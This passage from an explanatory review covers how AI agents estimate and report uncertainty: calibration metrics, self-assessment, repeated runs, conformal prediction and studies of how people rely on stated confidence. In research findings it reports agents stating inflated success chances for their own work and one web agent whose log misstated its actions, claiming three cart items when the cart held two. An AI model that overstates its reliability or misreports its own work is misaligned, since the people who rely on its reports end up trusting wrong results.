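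All these measures depend on the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from their benchmark, the agents' calibration improved noticeably. They explain that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. ECE also changes with the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.

### Asking the agent

The easiest method is to ask an agent for the probability of success, but the answer is usually too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software repair tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the one that did the repair, estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished repair, or after being told to look for bugs in it.

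| Model and success rate | AUROC: before / after / bug search | ECE: before / after / bug search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |

After reading the repairs, the agents predicted average success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%. For all three models, the ranking was slightly better before the work than after it, although the agents had less information then. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair distracts the agent from how hard the task is.

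Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. The repair failed. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad repairs by about the same amount. Recalibrating the ordinary estimates worked far better for that model, reducing the ECE to 0.01.

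Newer models are also overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. The gap was much larger on research problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.103 × 0.897 ≈ 0.092. Because the model chose the problems, the set probably contained its worst overestimates, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

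Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Some models are also fairly well calibrated when they aren't working as agents. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086.

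Models' tendency to favour their own work may be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's repairs on 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets. GPT rated its own repairs 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs above its own, by 19 points.

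Feedback helps some models decide which tasks to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding tasks in a row. Each task paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and told it the outcome of each one it attempted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more tasks and earned more, but after nine tasks every model still predicted success more than half of the time.

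The planner also has to specify what the confidence is about. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) has a second agent estimate how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would give a more positive answer than the first agent's. An estimate of 50 would mean that the answer lies in the middle of the defensible range, not that it has a 50% chance of being correct. The estimate covers uncertainty from the choice of analysis, so a planner who wants to know about mistakes in the code has to ask about them separately.

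### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the simplest confidence score is the product of these probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.68. Longer texts get lower scores just because they are longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.68 to the power of ⅓, or 0.88.

These scores require no extra model calls, but *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most frontier models do not consistently provide the probabilities needed to calculate them. The scores also measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is right. For example, code that reads a date as month first can be just as predictable as code that reads it as day first, even when only one is correct.

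On customer service tasks, Oh and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66 from token probabilities with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) got 0.21 on airline tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, meaning that runs with more probable text tended to fail more often. Reversing the score would have helped there, but the relationship between probability and correctness can change direction. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched written reasoning on and off in the same 8-billion-parameter model. High answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

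### Agreement among repeated runs

The planner can also run the agent ten times and count how many runs agree. If eight give 2.1 minutes and two give 1.4, the agreement is 80%. For answers in words, semantic entropy first groups those with the same meaning, such as "2.1 minutes" and "about 126 seconds". It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers in one group give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69.

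Agents' outputs are harder to group by meaning than short answers are. A program that compares meanings might group "journeys were shorter after the lane opened" with "the lane cut journey times", although only the second makes a claim about cause. Lin and colleagues add that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. Repeating whole runs also takes a lot of computation, and if a run deletes a file or sends a message, the next one starts from a different situation.

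Even when answers are grouped perfectly, agreement between runs measures only how stable an answer is. Suppose an agent answers each of 100 questions ten times, and its most common answer is right on 80 of them. All ten runs agree on 70 of those 80 questions and on 10 of the other 20. A user who accepts only unanimous answers gets 80 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Extra runs won't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time, as the agent in the eye clinic study did.

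*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's default answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing and are wrong. According to Althoubi, the study found that semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models.

They also recur when different people run the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of cases for every person who ran them. A few of those questions may have been ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Part of the agreement between runs also came from the position of the multiple-choice options rather than their content.

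Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per problem on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models on all five benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. But reasoning also made problems with fewer than half of the answers correct 2.7 times rarer, so the two effects roughly cancelled out when the most common answer was chosen.

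### Comparing the methods on the same runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared three families of methods on five models and four datasets of tool-use tasks, three of which were in customer service. The models were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. For each task, the researchers recorded one run and measured how well each score predicted whether that run succeeded. They used three more runs to calculate the agreement scores.

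| Score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on the actions taken | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three runs and a small comparison model | 0.603 |

Repeated runs were often the best method, and self-assessment was the best of those that took little compute. The averages overstate the performance of every family of methods with several variants, because they use the best variant for each model and dataset. On average, agreement on actions beat self-assessment by only 0.014 AUROC and took about four times as much compute. The advantage was larger on the airline tasks, where agreement gave the highest AUROC for four of the five models and one form of self-assessment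 fell as low as 0.23.

No method worked in every setting. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the token score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using the first step alone gave 0.23. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, and there the judged agreement between runs scored 0.34. The judge was mostly comparing failed runs with other failed runs, so matching failures produced high confidence scores. Many of the figures have margins of error, typically about 0.10 either way.

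Signs of trouble during a run may add some information. Ma and colleagues combine token probabilities with events such as failed tool calls, empty responses and repeated actions, and trace how uncertainty at one step affects later steps that depend on it. With MiniMax-M2.7, their method had an average AUROC of 0.718 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.694 for the best existing method.

### Conformal prediction

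Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers with a known error rate, instead of a probability for one answer. Suppose the planner has 99 earlier questions of the same kind with known answers, called calibration cases, and wants ranges that miss the truth at most 10% of the time:

1. For each calibration case, compute how far the agent's estimate was from the true answer.
2. Sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest and take number (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Say the 90th smallest error is 0.8 minutes.
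3. For the new question, report the agent's estimate plus or minus 0.8 minutes, so 1.3 to 2.9.

This works if the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the threshold. The method works even if the agent is inaccurate, but a worse agent gets wider ranges.

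The method can also use agreement among repeated runs as its score. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that the runs on one question do not have to be independent for the guarantee to hold, but the sets of possible answers grow if the runs share errors.

The 90% is an average over questions, so the ranges could contain the truth 99% of the time on easy questions and far less often on hard ones. The planner also needs calibration cases with known answers, and almost none exist for the effects of bus lanes.

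The guarantee weakens within a run because each step depends on earlier ones. If the agent merges two tables wrongly at step 2, then step 5 works on a table unlike those in the calibration cases, and that step's error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Treating the whole run as one case avoids this problem as long as new runs resemble the old ones, but it doesn't identify the step that failed.

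Errors also add up across steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a run as covered only if the set at every step contains the right answer. With ten steps and a 10% error rate at each, in the worst case every run has a miss. An error target of 1% per step would keep the total at or below 10%, provided each step's guarantee holds. But with 99 calibration cases, the threshold would then be the largest error among them, and the sets could be too wide to use.

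### Why confidence in the steps does not multiply

A run's chance of success can't be calculated from an agent's confidence in each step alone, even if that confidence is calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half of the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, a confidence of 50% in each step is still calibrated, but the run never succeeds.

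With ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the answer depends on how the failures overlap:

- If the steps are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.
- If all the failures fall in the same runs, only 5% of runs fail and 95% succeed.
- If no two failures ever fall in the same run, 10 × 5% = 50% of runs fail and 50% succeed.

Any value from 50% to 95% is possible. These figures apply when a run succeeds only if every step does, so the agent never repairs a failed step. Real agents often repair failed steps, as the planner's agent did when it corrected the misspelt column name, so a run can succeed more often than we would calculate from the step figures.

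Multiplying probabilities across steps gives the chance that the whole run is correct if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. These conditional probabilities are harder to estimate because fewer runs reach each later step without an error.

Lin and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates of mistake-free runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where software can check after each action whether the agent has moved further from its goal. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates at each of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through them without a mistake. The actual share was 62%, because failures tended to fall in the same runs.

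Multiplying the confidence an agent states for each step usually overestimates the chance that the whole chain is right. If an agent states 95% for each of four independent steps but is right 85% of the time, the product is 81% and the true figure is 52%. In a separate experiment by Lin and colleagues with chains of four questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single steps to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

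### Confidence at checkpoints along a run

An agent can instead estimate at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the step number and was fitted to how often other runs at that step succeeded. The first task was HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by looking up articles in at most six steps. The household tasks allowed up to 50 steps.

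| Task and model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. In the household tasks, successful runs finished early and failing ones continued towards the step limit, so the step number was a good predictor. It predicted little on HotpotQA, where most runs took three steps. On the same HotpotQA questions, the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, ranked runs better than the step number did, but the model was overconfident at every step.

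Recalibrating the Llama model's estimates brought their ECE below 0.001 and their AUROC to 0.498. The recalibrated estimates were close to 11% at every checkpoint, which makes them a real-data example of the constant forecast described earlier.

Pooling all the checkpoints can hide errors that change over the course of a run. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence at 100 early checkpoints, where 85 of the runs succeed, and at 50 late ones, where 20 succeed. Overall, 105 out of 150 succeed, which is 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the agent's confidence is 15 percentage points too low early and 30 points too high late. Lin and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen2.5-32B, whose confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence late in the run.

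A change in an agent's confidence during a run doesn't reliably warn of failure either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call in software repair tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge the unfinished work, and its confidence usually fell. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 58% a quarter of the way through the run and 17% three quarters of the way through. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

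In the household runs, a warning would also have to come early. Among runs with an error, the first error occurred on average about a third of the way through with Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's average confidence in that first wrong action was 86%, and only 10% of its runs with an error still succeeded. For Llama, the figures were 84% and 8%.

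## How people respond to stated uncertainty

A confidence score can prevent a mistake only if it changes what the user does with the result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates trust, a belief about an AI system, from reliance, the act of accepting or rejecting its output. Too much trust leads people to accept wrong results (misuse or over-reliance), and too little leads them to reject correct ones (disuse or under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means accepting correct results and rejecting or checking incorrect ones.

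Suppose the planner receives 100 results from agents in a year, and 80 are correct. The planner can't tell which ones are wrong and accepts 90% of the results. After a colleague warns that agents make mistakes, the planner accepts only 60%, but still can't tell which ones are wrong.

| | Correct results (80) | Wrong results (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 before the warning, 48 after | 18 before, 12 after |
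| Rejected or checked | 8 before, 32 after | 2 before, 8 after |

After the warning, the planner rejects 30 more results, of which six are wrong and 24 are correct. The share of accepted results that are wrong stays at 20%. Checking 30 more results at random would also have caught six errors on average. A useful warning would lower acceptance of wrong results much more than acceptance of correct ones, so an experiment that shows only a fall in trust hasn't shown an improvement.

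### Uncertainty for the whole answer or for its parts

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how finely an AI system should divide up its uncertainty. They asked 192 people in the US without medical jobs to answer eight hard yes/no medical questions. Each question came with a prewritten answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

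Each person saw one of four versions. The first showed no uncertainty, and the second showed a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth shaded doubtful words in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with correct AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Final answers correct |
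|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree more often with both correct and wrong answers, by about the same amount, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The single percentage slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed or checked. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy.

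The percentages were the model's own estimates, which are often too high, so more accurate estimates might have had a better effect. The versions also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the drop in checking may come from the diagram rather than the level of detail.

### A hedge has to be in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment that varied what an AI system reported and where it expressed doubt. In the puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI worker picks one from a set that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 participants recorded moves and asked whether they would accept each one. The AI worker had picked the right piece in about 36% of the moves.

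| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

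Participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones when they saw only the original message. The description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. The equivalent for the planner would be a line such as "dates read as month/day", which anyone who knows the table can recognize as wrong.

Researchers who knew the right answers placed the best hedges, so no working system could copy them. The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were attached to 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, and acceptance of those 13 dropped from 87% to 49%. Compared with the description alone, these hedges made the AI worker seem less confident, by 29 points out of 100, but did not help people tell correct moves from wrong ones. Acceptance fell by 18 percentage points for correct moves and 7 for wrong ones, although neither change was statistically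 significant.

Later papers disagree about what Kim and colleagues found in 2024 when they tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but...". Villavicencio and colleagues write that the phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers, while Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

Explanations can affect people's confidence in an answer even when they don't mention uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each judged 40 answers from a language model, estimating the chance that each was correct. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

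When people read ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). Steyvers and colleagues think that people read the explanations superficially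 and used length as a sign of quality.

The wording also affected how likely people thought an answer was to be correct. Their estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability. For those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment saw only matched wording.

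Even in the matched cases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all these experiments, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and all the questions had short answers, so the effect sizes may differ for a report on a long analysis.

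### Words, numbers, ranges and graphics

Words like "likely" and "probably" don't specify a number, so each reader has to supply one. A planner might read "the lane probably saved time" as a 60% chance and a councillor as 90%. Readers base their estimates on how often they think such things happen, how much is at stake and how the speaker usually talks. The participants in the Steyvers experiment put "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order, but they may not have agreed on how far apart the phrases were.

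The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives numerical definitions for the probability phrases in its reports. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood these phrases (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

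Pairing a word with a number also makes the statement testable. If an agent marks 50 results as "likely (about 70%)" and only 25 are correct, the user can see that it is overconfident. With "likely" alone, the user and the developer could disagree about how many should have been correct. The number still has to be accurate, and readers need to know where it came from. One participant in the medical study complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined".

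Graphics may help, depending on their design. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which graphics that showed uncertainty in ranked levels helped people adjust their use of a model. However, Villavicencio and colleagues' own results show that a clear diagram can discourage checking.

None of the experiments described so far tested a range around an estimate, such as 1.2 to 3.0 minutes, so they don't show whether a range would make the planner more cautious than a single figure would. A planner may take a narrow range as a sign that the whole analysis is sound, even though the range covers only the noise in the journey times.

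### Track records and stated limitations

Users can also judge an agent by how it did on earlier tasks. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. The players' teams chose AI teammates from 16 agents with anonymous nicknames. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before settling on a final answer.

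The teams' first answers were correct 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing perfectly between the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams must have answered some questions correctly when both AI answers were wrong. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the possible cases, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

When players revised an answer, they based 54.8% of decisions on agreement between AI answers and only 2.2% on confidence scores. Ignoring the scores was sensible, because decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. Watching the agents play was more useful. When the two AI answers differed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

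On other questions, the team had to decide in advance whether to let an agent answer by itself. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by sometimes turning their agents off than they would have by always leaving them on. But 73% of the decisions to turn an agent off came later than ideal, when the agent might already have lost points. The teams weren't randomly assigned to different displays, so the study can't prove what caused the improvement. Quiz players also learn the right answer within seconds, while the planner may never learn how much time the lane saved.

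Telling people about a system's limitations in advance seems to have little effect on how closely their trust matches its performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions by a program that classifies images of skin lesions. Some participants first received an introduction explaining that small changes to an image, such as a rotation or a blur, could greatly alter the prediction. This and the other introductions had small and inconsistent effects. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the program's measured performance, while the set of cases that people saw explained about 31%.

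The second figure probably overstates how much people learned from the cases. The program was more accurate on some sets of cases than on others, so the gap between trust and accuracy would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions about 5%. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants weren't told the true diagnoses. People can't judge a program by its track record unless they know which earlier results were correct; otherwise they can only judge how plausible those results looked.

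### When to require a check

Showing uncertainty is easiest to justify when the estimate is reliable and the user can act on it, as with the well-placed hedges in the puzzle study. But Poelitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores led people to accept the more confident recommendations without improving their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI system. A planner who reads "60% confident" has the same difficulty unless they can check the result, for example by counting the rows or asking a bus driver.

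Many people don't check a chatbot's answers, whatever the answers look like. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and recorded which web pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. A warm tone made people agree more often with wrong answers. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not.

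Users cannot safely rely on their own confidence to decide when to check an AI system's results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages or AI explanations to judge whether claims were true. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and the effect continued after the system was gone.

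Designs that force people to check an AI system's advice depend less on the user's habits. One kind requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these designs reduced over-reliance, as reported by Ventura and colleagues. But participants disliked them and rated the most effective ones lowest.

Committing to an answer first can also make users overconfident when the AI system repeats their mistake. In the quiz matches, when one of the two AI answers matched a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer in 64.5% of cases. A planner who guesses a saving of two minutes before reading the agent's figure of 2.1 minutes may become too sure of that figure. Checking the figure against the data, such as by counting journeys per day, avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on the planner's first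 guess.

### Checking long runs and data analyses

Nearly all of these experiments concern single answers or moves that a person can read in a minute or two. The evidence on long agent runs comes from much smaller studies. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent with 12 people each. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong result in 10 of 12 completed attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. In another task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two.

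The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so these figures are rough, but it is worrying that a clearer display could make a wrong result more convincing. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

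In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) studied ten scientists using a data-analysis agent. Each scientist spent about an hour analysing their own tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific work, running on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The scientists sent 100 requests in total, the agent replied with 1,180 messages, and a built-in AI reviewer added 400.

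Eight of the ten scientists had difficulty following what the agent was doing. One decided to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The scientists wanted to check its work, and went ahead without looking in only eight of the 209 coded moments when a result was available to inspect. Getting the right evidence was harder, because a biologist needs to zoom in and switch between image layers to judge whether the agent outlined a cell correctly, and all 75 of the agent's graphics were static. Four participants opened their data in a separate image viewer, 17 times in total, and one of them didn't get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

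The researchers did not plant errors or vary the agent's stated confidence, so the study can't show how many mistakes these checks caught or whether a warning would have helped. It does show how much work it can take before someone can check a result they doubt. A note flagging doubtful cell outlines would probably have helped these biologists most if it had opened the image at those cells.

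## What a report to the user should say, and when to give no answer

The planner in the bus lane example has three reasons to doubt the saving of 2.1 minutes. The confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.0 minutes, other defensible analyses give savings from 1.4 to 2.4 minutes, and the agent's run may contain a mistake. The agent should report these separately, because each calls for a different response.

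### Why one confidence number is not enough

Suppose the agent is correct in 80% of its runs on this kind of task. A 95% confidence interval takes a correct run for granted, so the chance that the interval from a randomly chosen run contains the true value is

coverage = r × c₁ + (1 − r) × c₀,

where r is the run reliability, c₁ is the share of intervals from correct runs that contain the true value, and c₀ is the same share for incorrect runs. If intervals from incorrect runs always miss, coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 76%.

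That is the worst case, because some mistakes barely move the estimate, like the one that lost 184 eyes in the eye clinic study. If half of the intervals from incorrect runs still contain the true value, coverage is 86%. Both figures assume that the 80% applies to this task and that 95% of the intervals from correct runs contain the true value, which requires the method to be sound as well as the code.

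Widening the interval from 95% to 99.9% raises the worst-case coverage only from 76% to 79.9%. To be sure of 90% coverage with 95% intervals, the planner would need an agent that is correct in 0.90/0.95 ≈ 95% of runs.

If the agent reported only "76% confidence", the planner could not tell what to do. The same 76% could come from an agent that makes no mistakes in carrying out 99% of its runs but computes intervals that are too narrow and contain the true value only 77% of the time. The planner should question that agent's statistical assumptions, but should look for mistakes in the run with the original agent. Lin and colleagues also object that a single score comes late, and the errors that affected it may have happened many steps earlier.

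Statistical and analytic-choice uncertainty can share one interval, because their variances roughly add. The four savings of 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.4 minutes average 1.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. If each analysis has a standard error of 0.46, the combined figure is

√(0.46² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.60,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.1 minutes. This treats the four analyses as equally credible answers to the same question.

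Run reliability can't be included in this sum because an agent that misreads dates can be wrong by any amount in either direction, so nobody knows what variance to add. It is better to report it separately, with the evidence for it. If the 80% comes from 32 correct results in 40 test runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, and the worst-case coverage from 62% to 85%.

### A weak report and a better one

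Both of these reports describe the same invented result. The first is what an agent might write without further instructions:

> The new bus lane cut journey times by 2.1 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0, p < 0.001). Confidence in this result: 90%.

The second is longer, but its first paragraph is enough for a reader in a hurry:

> After the bus lane opened on 1 March, journeys on the route took 2.1 minutes less on average than before (29.3 minutes against 31.4), with a range of 1.2 to 3.0 minutes from chance variation between journeys. This comparison does not show how much of the saving came from the lane. If anything else changed on the route around 1 March, such as the timetable, the traffic lights or roadworks, the lane may have saved less than 2.1 minutes, or nothing. The table has no information about such changes. Three other reasonable analyses gave 1.4, 1.7 and 2.4 minutes.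 The choice that matters most is whether to include the day a water main burst, which the 2.1 figure leaves out. The data contain all 800 journeys expected on 20 weekdays before the opening and 20 after it, but no weekend journeys. The checks covered the number of journeys per day, the first and last dates, and a separate recalculation of both averages. They did not include a comparison with a similar route or a review of the code by a person. In 40 test analyses with known answers, this agent calculated the right number in 32, but those tests did not cover questions about causes. The project folder contains the data file, the code, the full log, the prompts and the name of the model.

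The second report would probably save the planner from the most serious mistake. The agent doesn't know that the council retimed the traffic lights on 1 March, but the fourth paragraph may remind the planner. The weak report gives the planner no reason to think about traffic lights.

Listing the checks that were not done is as important as listing those that were, because a reader who sees three successful checks may assume that somebody also read the code. The report also replaces the agent's 90%, which had no stated basis, with a count that the planner can question, for example by asking whether the test tables were like this one and whether the tests used the same model.

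If the agent replaced any data, it should state this next to the result in its report. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that lost access to one configuration of a climate model and substituted another. It recorded the change correctly in its log, but the substitution changed what the set of simulations meant. They point out that without a declared policy on substitutions, people discover such a change only if they audit the log afterwards.

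The project folder needs a record of the whole run, not just the final script. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) say that others should be able to reproduce the entire run. Their record contains the plan, the tool calls, the data and model versions, any human approvals and the evaluation results. They also want it to include the model's settings, the sources it retrieved, its uncertainty estimates and the computing environment. A planner who reruns the analysis next year with a newer model can then see what changed.

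### Scales from climate science, intelligence and metrology

Other fields have standard ways to express uncertainty, and an agent can use them in its reports. No single one covers all three kinds of uncertainty.

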